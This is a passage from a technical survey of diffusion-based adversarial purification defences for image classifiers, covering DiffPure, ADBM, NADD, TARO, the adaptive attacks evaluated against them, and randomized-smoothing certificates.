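*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025, since revised) measures how far DiffPure's output is from the clean image. Liu and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images using PGD at 8/255 and purified them in three ways. The standard version follows the steps above. The reverse-only version skips the added noise and runs the reverse process directly on the attacked image. The third, called DDIM, adds noise but then uses a deterministic reverse process. The PSNR figures below are approximate because they are converted from average ℓ2 distances.

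| Version | ℓ2 distance, attacked → purified | PSNR, attacked → purified | SSIM, attacked → purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.08 → 3.64 | 34.2 → 23.7 dB | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| Reverse-only | 1.15 → 3.08 | 33.7 → 25.1 dB | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.08 → 2.81 | 34.2 → 25.9 dB | 0.964 → 0.869 |

The standard version makes the squared error about 11 times larger. The largest error in any colour value rises from 8 steps to about 81. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the ℓ2 distance rises from 3.5 to 17.7, which lowers the PSNR by about 14 dB.

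This error has little to do with the attack. When Liu and Wei replaced the perturbation with random noise of up to ±8/255, the distance rose from 1.00 to 3.60, almost exactly as before. Purification brought the images closer to the originals only when the noise was much stronger. At ±32/255 the distance fell slightly, from 4.02 to 3.82, and at ±128/255 it fell from 16.05 to 9.31. (One table labels the first of these noise levels 16/255, but the distance fits 32/255, the level given in the text.)

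### The model's own random draws

DiffPure's output depends mostly on the random numbers it draws. When Liu and Wei purified the same image repeatedly with different draws, the directions in which the image moved had an average correlation of only 0.22. When they kept the draws the same and varied the input within the attacker's budget, the correlation was 0.93. The draws caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as the changes to the input.

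They also measured how widely the images spread around their average. A set of slightly altered copies of one image had a radius of 1.00 before purification. Purification increased the radius to 3.28 when the draws varied and reduced it to 0.24 when they were fixed.

For any one set of random draws, DiffPure pulls a neighbourhood of images towards a single point, which Liu and Wei call the anchor point. This point is the purifier's output for the clean image with the same draws. It differs from the clean image, since the outputs cluster within about 0.24 of the anchor point but are about 3.6 from the clean image.

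Averaging the outputs over many draws would reduce the error, but not below that of the attacked image. The squared distance of the outputs from the original is their squared spread plus the squared distance of the average image from the original. A total distance of 3.64 and a spread of 3.28 therefore put the average image about 1.6 from the original, which is less than half the distance of a single output but more than the attacked image's 1.08.

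### Accuracy when the attacker knows the draws

Liu and Wei also ran a test in which the attacker computes the perturbation using the same draws that the purifier later uses. They used PGD on CIFAR-10 and BPDA on ImageNet, where the full gradient took too long to compute.

| Dataset and budget | Clean images | Draws unknown | Draws unknown, with EOT | Draws known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.0% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
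| ImageNet, 4/255 | 67.2% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Researchers disagree about whether the last column measures security fairly, since a real attacker would not normally know the random draws. It is useful here because it shows how much protection remains when the attacker does know them.

EOT does not close the gap because it optimises a perturbation for the average over random draws, while the purifier uses one particular set. Perturbations computed for two different sets of draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. Perturbations computed with EOT had a correlation of 0.17 with those computed for the actual draws. Liu and Wei argue that EOT is in effect a transfer attack from one version of the purifier to another. When they computed perturbations for one set of draws and tested them on another, accuracy was 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet, slightly higher than with unknown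 draws.

They explain the effect of these low correlations with a geometric model. Near a given image, one direction matters far more than the rest, and a perturbation fools the system if its component along that direction exceeds some threshold. With a correlation of 0.17, that component is only 17% of the perturbation's length, so the attack succeeds only on images whose threshold is lower than that. To test the model, they took an ordinary classifier without a purifier and gradually turned random perturbations towards the adversarial direction. Accuracy did drop abruptly, typically falling from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the way.

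Liu and Wei conclude that most of DiffPure's reported robustness comes from this randomness. Their figures probably overstate its share, because they used only 40 PGD steps and 15 draws per step for EOT. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used 200 steps and 20 draws, and reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.8% without knowing the draws in advance. The 23.7% accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the draws is about half of 45.8%, whereas it is about a third of the accuracy Liu and Wei reported. More steps might lower the 23.7% too.

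### The compression rate

The remaining protection comes from the shrinking of the neighbourhood. Write f_ξ for the purifier with a fixed set of draws, ξ. For a small perturbation,

f_ξ(x + δ) ≈ f_ξ(x) + Jδ

where f_ξ(x) is the anchor point and the matrix J describes how the purifier transforms small changes. The compression rate is the size of the change after purification divided by its size before:

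CR = ‖f_ξ(x + δ) − f_ξ(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

A rate of 1 means no shrinkage, and 0 means the change disappears. Liu and Wei average the rate over random perturbations as large as the attacker is allowed to make, so they can estimate it without computing gradients. The table gives the average rate on CIFAR-10, followed by robust accuracy when the attacker knows the draws. The model's full noising process has 1,000 steps, and DiffPure normally uses 100 of them.

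| Steps | Standard | Reverse-only | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55, 0.1% | 0.46, 0.6% | 0.64, 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.42, 1.0% | 0.36, 3.5% | 0.50, 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.30, 8.6% | 0.25, 18.5% | 0.36, 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.23, 23.7% | 0.20, 34.9% | 0.28, 10.9% |
| 150 | 0.20, 35.3% | 0.18, 43.0% | 0.24, 15.6% |

All three versions follow roughly the same curve. For example, the standard version at 150 steps and the reverse-only version at 100 both have rates of about 0.20 and accuracies of about 35%. Covering the perturbation with noise is not essential, since the reverse-only version adds no noise at the start and still shrinks differences the most. The noising step shrinks them by at most about 10%, so nearly all the compression happens in the reverse process.

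The shape of the curve comes from the classifier. With a rate of 0.23, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to roughly 1.8/255 before it reaches the classifier. Robust accuracy should therefore roughly equal the share of images that the classifier still gets right at that smaller budget. Liu and Wei measured this share at the anchor points and predicted 26.0% for the standard version, 40.9% for reverse-only and 10.6% for DDIM. The actual figures were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. The first two predictions were too high, possibly because the rate is an average over random perturbations, and an attacker can look for one that the purifier shrinks less.

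The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. The same method predicts 42.2% accuracy for the standard sampler, but the diffusion purifier that Liu and Wei attacked kept only 29.5%. The test set-ups may have differed, since the accuracies on clean images also differ (73.6% and 68.5%).

FID is a much worse guide to robustness. Purification lowers it, so the purified images are closer to clean ones as a collection. But the reverse-only version had its lowest FID (0.150) at 20 steps, where robust accuracy was 3.5%. At 150 steps, FID was worse (0.201) and robust accuracy was 43.0%. Distance in CLIP's representation is misleading too. By this measure, 10 steps of the standard version brought images closer to their originals, with robust accuracy of 0.1%, while 150 steps moved them further away, with robust accuracy of 35.3%.

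### Which changes survive

The reverse process moves an image towards higher probability. A simple case shows why this shrinks some differences much more than others. Suppose natural images follow a bell curve with variance σ² along some direction. One small step of size h towards higher probability multiplies the difference between two images along that direction by

1 − h/σ²

With h = 0.001, if natural images vary a lot along the direction (σ² = 1), each step keeps 99.9% of the difference, and about 90% remains after 100 steps. If they hardly vary (σ² = 0.01), each step keeps 90%, and only about 0.003% remains after 100 steps.

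Liu and Wei derive a similar result for diffusion models by assuming that natural images vary in relatively few directions. Under this assumption, the purifier strongly compresses changes that lead away from the set of natural images and largely preserves changes along it. As a check, they followed a random perturbation through the reverse process. It shrank quickly at first and then more and more slowly, as expected if the remaining part lay along the set. This evidence is indirect because they didn't test attacks confined to the set.

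A perturbation that looks like natural variation should therefore survive purification. Wesego and Rooshenas tested a version of DiffPure against DiffBreak, an attack that uses low-frequency perturbations and is designed to keep the image looking similar to the original. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, though they tested only 64 images in each of three trials.

### In what sense DiffPure removes the perturbation

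DiffPure removes much of an ordinary perturbation in the sense that, with the same random draws, a clean image and a slightly altered copy come out much more alike than they went in. But it also changes both images, so it does not separate x' into the clean image and the attacker's perturbation, although it can recover the label. Estimating δ by subtracting DiffPure's output from its input gives a relative error of about 3.4, while a purifier that did nothing would have an error of 1.

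Liu and Wei recommend that designers of future purifiers look for high accuracy at the anchor points and strong compression around them. Neither criterion requires the anchor point to resemble the original image.

Their results leave open whether a different purifier could recover the original image. DiffPure uses a model trained to generate images, not to undo attacks. An ideal purifier would leave every clean image unchanged and shrink only changes that lead away from the set of natural images. It could then recover the original whenever the perturbation consisted entirely of such changes.

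### Training the reverse process to end at the clean image

Li and colleagues' Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model (ADBM) comes closest to this goal. They argue that DiffPure relies on clean and attacked images becoming nearly the same once noise is added, and that this does not happen at the noise levels DiffPure can use. ADBM therefore fine-tunes the diffusion model on attacked images, so that the reverse process starts from a noisy attacked image and ends at the clean one.

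Training requires intermediate images along this path. Write α_t for the value of α at step t, and α_T for its value at the step where the reverse process begins. The intermediate image is

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · z + c_t · δ

c_t = α_T(1 − α_t) / (√α_t (1 − α_T))

During the reverse process, c_t falls from √α_T to zero, roughly in step with the noise. At the start, the image still contains the whole perturbation, scaled down by the same factor as the picture. If α_T is 0.90, for example, c_t starts at 0.95 and has fallen to 0.46 by the time α_t reaches 0.95. Li and colleagues derived this schedule so that the purifier can run without access to δ.

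The network learns to minimise the squared distance between its estimate and the clean image:

L = E‖x − x_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Here x_θ is the network's estimate of the clean image from x_t. Unlike DiffPure's original training, this training penalises the network for leaving any of the perturbation in the picture. It also makes the defence depend again on the attacks used in training. On CIFAR-10, ADBM raised robust accuracy by an average of 4.4 points over DiffPure, with similar accuracy on clean images. That is a modest gain for a model trained specifically for the task. Robust accuracy measures only whether the predicted labels are correct, so the gain does not show whether the anchor point moved closer to the original.

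Another of their experiments suggests that DiffPure's newly drawn detail contributes little to its robustness. With the deterministic DDIM sampler, reducing the reverse process from 100 steps to one changed robust accuracy only from 41.2% to 41.4%, even though a single step returns roughly the average of the plausible originals, without newly drawn detail. The standard sampler, with 100 random steps, scored only about four points higher.

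### Pulling the output towards the received image

Nguyen and colleagues' method, Noise-Amplified Diffusion Defence (NADD), instead tries to keep the output near the input. It adds roughly 50 times as much noise as DiffPure, relative to the picture, which leaves almost nothing of the image. It then guides the reverse process back towards the image it received. The target for this guidance is

x' + u

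where u points in a random direction and its length is drawn from a chosen range. The possible targets therefore form a ring around x'. Each reverse step blends the diffusion model's usual update with a step towards the target. The weight on the target falls as the noise falls, and becomes zero before the end.

The reason for using a ring is that an output too close to x' would contain the perturbation again. But the ring is centred on the attacked image, because the purifier doesn't have the clean one. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to the one that leads back to the original. The target's distance from the clean image is therefore about

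√(‖δ‖² + ‖u‖²)

which is slightly more than the distance of the attacked image itself. Any movement towards the original has to come from the diffusion model.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with strong enough guidance, the image is very likely to be within the ring's outer radius of the input when guidance stops. The theorem does not cover the remaining reverse steps. Its guarantee for the inner radius is very weak. With 38 steps, it ensures only about a 0.5% chance that the image is more than about 0.005 from the input.

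In the NADD experiments, keeping the purified image close to the input made the defence less robust. When the guidance continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation. Stopping the guidance earlier raised robust accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images. The final version of NADD scored 59.5% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT and 71.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 66.0% and 63.4% respectively for an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet it scored 44.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.2% for the best earlier purifier in the comparison, and took about one second per image instead of 47. AutoAttack was the weaker of the two attacks against NADD on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet score may overstate its robustness.

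According to the abstract, NADD does not rely on obfuscated gradients, but Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that the extra noise helps by deceiving white-box attacks. By Liu and Wei's account, that part of the robustness would disappear if the attacker knew the random draws. The main results don't include a test with known draws or a measurement of the distance between the purified and clean images.

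### Combining coarse and fine estimates

TARO, the image prior of Wesego and Rooshenas, tries to recover detail without restoring the perturbation. At each step it makes two noisy copies of the current image and denoises both. The heavily noised copy gives a coarse estimate, u_c, which has lost most of the perturbation but also some real detail. The lightly noised copy gives a fine estimate, u_f, which keeps more of both. (A variant adds a third noise level.) TARO then moves the image towards

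u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

If γ is between 0 and 1, the target is a blend of the coarse and fine estimates. The main tests use γ = 1.4, which puts the target beyond the fine estimate. Suppose the coarse estimate keeps 40% of a cat's fur texture and the fine one keeps 80%. With γ = 1.5, the target has 40% + 1.5 × (80% − 40%) = 100% of the texture. But the same formula applies to the perturbation. If the coarse estimate keeps 10% of it and the fine one keeps 50%, the target contains 70%. With γ = 3, the target would contain 130% of the perturbation the attacker added.

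The measured accuracies are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 73.6% at γ = 0.5 to 87.0% at γ = 1.5, then fell to 55.8% at γ = 3. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 93.1% to 91.5% between γ = 1.5 and γ = 3, so the loss came mainly from the attack. The best γ also depends on the attack. Under an ℓ2 attack, accuracy peaked at only 72.9%, at γ = 2. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two estimates raised the best ℓ2 accuracy to 89.1%, at γ = 1.5.

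The highest ℓ∞ score in the main comparison, 88.6%, was measured under an attack that approximated the gradient through the purifier in a single step. The 71.1% given earlier is a better guide to robustness because it comes from an attack through the whole search. With the learned perturbation prior, TARO kept 90.1% accuracy under the low-frequency attack that reduced the accuracy of the tested version of DiffPure to zero.

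Wesego and Rooshenas also write the expected squared distance between TARO's target and the true image as a squared bias plus a variance, both of which depend on γ. This decomposition explains why an intermediate γ can work best, but it does not bound either term. They do not report a measured distance between the purified and clean images.

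## Attackers who know about the purifier

A purifier g followed by a classifier f is itself a classifier, h(x') = f(g(x')). An attacker who knows both g and f can therefore search directly for a perturbation that makes h fail. Such attacks have removed much of the robustness that papers have reported for purifiers, although they don't prove that every purifier must fail.

### What the attacker needs

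Write J for the matrix that describes how the purifier's output responds to small changes in its input. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker follows is

∇L(h(x'), y) = Jᵀ · ∇L(f(x̂), y)

where x̂ = g(x') is the purified image. If g is a blur, for example, it removes a fine checkerboard pattern, and Jᵀ removes the same pattern from the gradient. The attacker then spends none of the budget on checkerboards and all of it on broader patterns that pass through the blur.

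The search works well if the attacker can compute this gradient, can predict the purifier's random draws well enough, and can afford the computation. Most purifiers have made at least one of these difficult:

- Purifiers that round colour values or run a long search have no convenient gradient. This has protected them least, because attackers have repeatedly found good approximations.
- Diffusion purifiers draw fresh random noise for every image. This still gives them some protection, and researchers disagree about how much of it counts as security.
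- Diffusion purifiers also run a large network many times per image, which makes attacks expensive. So far this seems to have hampered the researchers who test defences at least as much as it would hamper an attacker with one image.

Even an attacker who overcomes all three obstacles can succeed only if a successful perturbation exists within the budget. If a purifier left no such perturbation, every attack within that budget would fail. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between classes suggest that such a system is possible on the standard datasets.

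### The first broken purifiers

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both make gradients hard to obtain. PixelDefend changes an image to make it more likely under a generative model, and Defense-GAN replaces it with the closest image that a GAN can produce. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA to break PixelDefend and partly break Defense-GAN.

The guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues had usable gradients, but its original tests did not use them. Athalye and Carlini (2018) treated the denoiser and the classifier as one network, ran PGD on it, and broke the defence.

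Later purifiers had similar problems. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) tested DISCO, which does not use diffusion. It kept 47.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA, but 0% when they took gradients directly through it. They also tested SODEF, which is added to an existing network. The network kept 53.7% accuracy without SODEF. Adding SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.8% when the attack used inaccurate gradients, but accuracy was 49.3% with direct gradients, so the defence had made the network easier to attack.

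### DiffPure from 70.6% to 45.8%

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure through its gradients and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Computing these gradients with the chain rule requires a lot of memory, because it needs the internal results of every step, and DiffPure takes about a hundred denoising steps. They used the adjoint method, which avoids storing these results by solving a second equation backwards through the process. This gives the exact gradient in theory, but in practice the numerical solver introduces errors.

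Lee and Kim instead took gradients through a shortened purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. These gradients come from a slightly different purifier, but they made the attack much stronger. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy when the attacker used the adjoint method and 46.84% when the attacker used the shortened purifier.

The choice of attack mattered too. With the better gradients, AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.60%, about 17 points higher than PGD with EOT did. AutoAttack is the usual test for adversarially trained networks, which are deterministic, so it overstates the robustness of random defences such as diffusion purifiers. BPDA was weaker still, leaving accuracy at 81.45%. *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds a separate loss at each denoising step, reduced accuracy to 46.88%, almost the same as Lee and Kim's figure.

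Li and colleagues, who developed ADBM, then computed gradients through the whole purifier. They used checkpointing, which stores only the image at each step and recomputes the rest to compute the gradients. Their attack used 200 PGD steps, with each step averaged over 20 random draws, and reduced accuracy to 45.83%. When they ran Lee and Kim's attack on the same test, accuracy was 51.13%, about five points higher. The difference from Lee and Kim's own published result was only one point. Doubling the number of steps or draws changed the result by less than half a point, which suggests that this kind of attack had reached its limit.

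Other diffusion purifiers did worse. GDMP, which steers the reverse process towards the image it received, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% in Lee and Kim's test. Li and colleagues measured 13.3% for ScoreOpt, compared with the 65.6% that Wesego and Rooshenas reported. The two tests may have used different versions of ScoreOpt, but an attack that only approximates the gradient could also explain much of the gap.

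### An attacker who knows the noise

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, changed what the attacker knows. In their deterministic white-box test, the attacker has the purifier's weights and also the exact random numbers that it will draw. Liu and Wei give the resulting accuracy as 16.8%. (Their own test with known draws left 23.7%.)

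The 16.8% figure is not exactly comparable with the earlier ones, because Liu and colleagues tested DiffPure-style purifiers with a smaller diffusion network than the original. When the attacker did not know the random draws, their standard version kept 47.3% accuracy under a fairly light attack and 41.0% under an attack as heavy as Li and colleagues'. Most of the drop to 16.8% therefore comes from the attacker knowing the draws.

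Liu and colleagues also revealed the random numbers to the attacker one part at a time. When the attacker knew only the initial noise, the DDIM version, which adds no noise after that, lost almost all its robustness, but the standard version, which adds more noise later, kept much of its robustness. They conclude that DiffPure works mostly by keeping the attacker from finding the most damaging direction. If it worked mainly by masking the perturbation with the initial noise, the two versions should have been about equally robust.

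### DiffBreak

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that an attacker can make the purifier help cause a misclassification, as well as get a perturbation through it. The purifier's denoiser is a neural network with adversarial examples of its own, so a small change to the input can steer the reverse process towards images that the classifier gets wrong.

The theorem describes the attack as modifying the denoiser's parameters, but the weights stay fixed. The proof essentially shows that the gradient of the combined system passes through the denoiser. This explains how the attack works but not how much it reduces accuracy, so that estimate has to come from the experiments.

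Kassis and colleagues also found faults in earlier code for computing exact gradients. A rounding difference made the denoiser run at slightly different diffusion times in the forward and backward calculations. For purifiers such as GDMP, which use the received image as a guide during the reverse process, the code ignored the gradients that pass through this guidance. This omission matters most for MimicDiffusion, which generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attacker using the faulty code gets no meaningful gradient. MimicDiffusion's published accuracy was about 92%.

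With the corrected gradients and a single purification of each attacked image, DiffPure kept 48.05%. Kassis and colleagues compare this with 62.11% from Liu and colleagues, but that figure matches the result for a version of DiffPure that Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned on attacks. Their figure for the ordinary version was 55.96%, so the new attack improves on theirs by about 8 points instead of 14. The new result is also slightly above the 45.83% from Li and colleagues, although the new attack used only ten steps.

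The larger drops came from purifying each image several times. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the middle column, an attack succeeds if any purified copy is misclassified, while in the last it has to change the majority vote. The tests used ten copies for DiffPure and GDMP and 128 for MimicDiffusion.

| Purifier and gradients | Every copy must be right | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
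| DiffPure, BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| DiffPure, corrected gradients | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP, BPDA | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| GDMP, corrected gradients | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| MimicDiffusion, corrected gradients | 4.3% | 27.7% |

The middle column is very strict. The attack ran for up to 100 steps, checked ten purified copies at each step and stopped at the first success, so DiffPure had up to 1,000 chances to misclassify each image. An error that occurs once in those checks may not recur when the attacker submits the image to the real system. A cleaner test purified only the final attacked image, 20 times, and counted any error as a failure. DiffPure's accuracy on that test was 30.9%. With MimicDiffusion's 128 copies, a 98% chance of classifying each copy correctly would leave only about an 8% chance of classifying them all correctly, so the majority vote is more informative.

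Kassis and colleagues then replaced the norm budget with a single limit, an LPIPS distance of 0.05 from the original image. Their low-frequency attack passes the image through a chain of small filters and optimises their weights, so that neighbouring pixels change together. Such changes survive the purifier's noise better than separate changes to individual pixels. Even with majority voting over 128 copies, DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was at most 3.1% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet.

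These scores are not comparable with those at 8/255, because the attack can change individual pixels by more than that. The same attack reduced an adversarially trained network to 0.8%, so purifiers share this weakness with other defences. The limit on the attack's changes relies on LPIPS, which can be fooled, although earlier work supports the threshold and Kassis and colleagues show example images.

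### The cost of a proper attack

An attack of 200 steps with 20 draws per step runs the purifier 4,000 times, with gradients. On 1,024 ImageNet-sized images, this took Liu and colleagues about a week on eight graphics cards, or roughly 1.3 card-hours per image. At that rate, attacking a million images would take a great deal of computing, but an attacker who needs only one image to get through would need very little.

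Researchers have more reason to limit the computation in each attack, because they have to attack hundreds of images for every defence they compare, and this inflates the defences' scores. On ImageNet at 4/255, Liu and colleagues' purifier scored 46.9% under an attack with 20 steps and 10 draws per step, but 35.3% under the full attack.

Some evaluations still use attacks that need less computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests a purifier for sound recordings with BPDA and EOT, because computing gradients through the reverse process is demanding. It leaves a rival purifier out of the adaptive test because of the computation required. The experience with DiffPure suggests treating such scores as provisional.

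*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) sets a better example. It tests purifiers for web pages that AI agents see as images, including online shop pages. The attack computes exact gradients through every run of the denoiser, and the paper checks whether the attack was strong enough. Scoring the attacked pages again with 32 new draws of noise changed the main results by at most 2.6 points, so they hardly depended on the particular noise. But continuing the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the second purifier's main score is probably too high. At a very large perturbation budget of 128/255, the two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35%. A stronger attack probably exists, unless guessing alone would score about that much.

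### Comparison with adversarial training

*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) points out that adversarial training does better under PGD with EOT, while purification does better under AutoAttack. A fair comparison therefore tests each defence with the attack that hurts it most. Li and colleagues did roughly this on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks and PGD with EOT on the purifiers. The network in the first row dates from 2023 and was trained on about 50 million generated images.

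| Defence | Clean images | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, adversarial training scores 23 points higher than ADBM and 28 points higher than DiffPure. Other purifiers have come closer under PGD with EOT, but their scores may be too high. Liu and colleagues report a best score of 69.6%, for a purifier fine-tuned on attacks, but they used only 20 steps with 10 draws each. A heavier attack, with 200 steps and 20 draws, lowered the scores of other purifiers in their paper by five to seven points. The fine-tuned AMRM-Pure of Dou and colleagues scored 62.1% under 200 steps, but even that attack may have been too weak.

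The order reverses for the other two norms. The network and ADBM had both trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but the network did badly against anything else, while ADBM remained robust. A defender who doesn't know which norm the attacker will use might therefore reasonably prefer the purifier.

Purifiers also do well against attackers who cannot compute gradients through them. On SVHN, Li and colleagues tried three attacks that only observe the system's outputs, and one transfer attack. ADBM's accuracy averaged 93.2%, almost the same as on clean images, while the best adversarially trained network averaged 81.4%. Purifiers therefore suit a company that puts one in front of someone else's model and keeps both private, as long as the attacker does not learn enough to build a copy.

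### Whether the randomness should count

Those who favour testing with known random draws want to learn whether the purifier weakens the perturbation or only hides the best direction of attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the random numbers to check the attack. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty. Once the attack succeeds, the researcher can restore the randomness gradually and see whether the success rate falls. Liu and colleagues add that the test can be realistic if an attacker learns the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" sequence.

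The opposing argument is that a well-built system draws fresh noise for every image, and the defender can reasonably keep that noise secret. On this view, the relevant accuracy for DiffPure is about 46% rather than 17%.

Both figures are useful. An attacker who knows the noise draws can do everything that other attackers can, so accuracy under the strongest possible attack with known draws is a lower bound on accuracy with fresh draws. The difference between the two is the protection that depends on keeping the noise secret.

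In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) fixed DiffPure's seed, and accuracy fell only from 88% to 67%. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the denoising, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. But they used a method from AutoAttack, which is weak against DiffPure. They also describe the initial noise as the only random part of the defence, so their test may have left the noise in the reverse steps random. If it did, the small drop agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that the standard version keeps much of its robustness until the attacker knows all the noise.

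### Trying the same image again

Fresh noise has a cost that a single test does not reveal. The attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and wait for an unlucky draw. If the system labels an attacked image correctly with probability p each time, the probability that it survives N independent attempts is

pᴺ

With p = 0.9, that is 35% after ten attempts and 4% after thirty. Lucas and colleagues point out that a deterministic defence does not have this problem, because it gives the same image the same answer every time.

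How much this matters depends on how the errors are spread across images. Suppose a defence scores 90% in a single test. If every image has a 90% chance of surviving each attempt, only 35% of images survive ten attempts. But if 90% of the images always survive and the rest never do, the score stays at 90%.

DiffPure partly fits the first case. Wang, Fu and colleagues found in *DiffHammer* that 46.3% of attacked images sometimes got the right label and sometimes the wrong one. As a result, testing each image once overstated DiffPure's robustness to ten attempts by 17.9 points. Some of these errors are unrelated to the attack. DiffPure labelled unattacked photographs correctly 91.0% of the time on average, but it labelled only 76.6% of them correctly in all ten attempts.

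The secrecy argument is therefore strongest where attempts are limited or a failed one has consequences, such as a login that locks after several tries. It is much weaker for spam and phishing filters, because attackers can often retry as much as they like, as Kassis and colleagues note. The attacker's goal also matters, since retrying helps a lot if they need to get one forbidden picture past a filter, but not at all if they need the system to be wrong every time.

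A defender could compute the noise from a secret key and the image, so that identical images always got the same answer. But the attacker could then change one pixel by one level and get new noise. Majority voting over several purified copies is a stronger defence because it reduces the effect of unlucky noise draws. In the DiffBreak tests, it raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 17.2% to 39.5%, but required purifying every image ten times. As the number of copies grows, the vote becomes nearly deterministic, and the attacker can target the average behaviour that EOT already estimates.

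### When the perturbation comes first

In all these tests, the defender commits to a purifier and the attacker then designs a perturbation against it. Image-protection tools reverse this order. An artist or photographer adds a perturbation to a picture before publishing it, to stop image generators from imitating or editing it. Anyone who wants to remove the perturbation can then choose a purifier.

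Let S(g, δ) measure how well purifier g removes perturbation δ. The person removing the perturbation wants S to be high, and the person adding it wants S to be low. For any such measure,

max over g of min over δ of S(g, δ) ≤ min over δ of max over g of S(g, δ)

The left side is the best result when the purifier is chosen first, and the right side is the result when the perturbation is chosen first. Choosing second is never a disadvantage, so a purifier that fails to defend a classifier can still succeed against a picture that is already public.

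Two papers from 2026 report that purification works well on pictures that were already protected, although neither compares the two orders. In January, Zheng, Xie and colleagues reported in *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* that one protection tool raised the share of generated portraits with no detectable face from 9% to 87%, and that purification lowered it to 14%. In March, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues tested six protection tools on 2,100 edits in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*. Compared with editing the protected pictures directly, purifying them first raised the PSNR of the edited pictures by 3 to 6 dB and lowered their FID by 50% to 70%. Both teams measured what a generator can do with the purified picture, so neither result shows that purification recovered the original.

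## What has been proved about restoration defences

A purifier that survives every attack tried so far may still fail against a better attack. A certificate rules this out for a given image and perturbation budget by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Researchers have certified systems that contain a denoiser and systems that mask out part of the image. These certificates cover the predicted label and don't show that the system recovered the clean image.

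### The guarantee one would want

Suppose that a purifier g always returns an image within some distance η of the clean one:

‖g(x + δ) − x‖ ≤ η for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If the classifier f also gives the same label to every image within η of x, the purified image always gets the label that f gives to x, so no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

This argument helps only if η is smaller than ε. Otherwise f already gives one label to every image the attacker can submit, and the system is safe without a purifier. Liu and Wei found that DiffPure's output is typically further from the original than the attacked image was, so tightening Nie and colleagues' bound for DiffPure would not bring η below ε.

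Good average restoration does not establish the bound either. An experiment measures the residual only for the perturbations researchers tried, but the bound must hold for every allowed δ. A purifier could leave an error of 0.1 for almost all perturbations and an error of 5 for one in a million. These rare failures would hardly change the average, but an attacker would look for them.

The condition on the classifier is also hard to check. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values.

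Some restoration problems allow a worst-case bound. In a scanned page where every pixel is either pure black (0) or pure white (1), rounding each value to the nearer of the two exactly undoes any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.5, so η is zero. This works because any two different pages of this kind differ by 1 at some pixel, which is more than twice the largest change the perturbation makes to any pixel.

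Photographs can be much closer together. By the halfway argument given earlier, no purifier can achieve η < ε for two photographs exactly 2ε apart. With a budget of 8/255, a fairly dark picture and a copy 16 steps brighter are such a pair. A purifier could still achieve η < ε for some photographs, but none of the purifiers described so far has been proved to do so.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate without any bound on restoration. The defender adds Gaussian noise, z, with standard deviation σ to every colour value, classifies many noisy copies, and takes a vote:

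s(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + z) = c)

Suppose f gives the winning class to at least a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. Cohen and colleagues proved that s then gives the same label to every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This is the two-class formula, which also works for more classes if all the losing classes are treated as a single class. A defender who also knows an upper bound, p₂, on the runner-up's share can use R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), which is at least as large as the two-class R.

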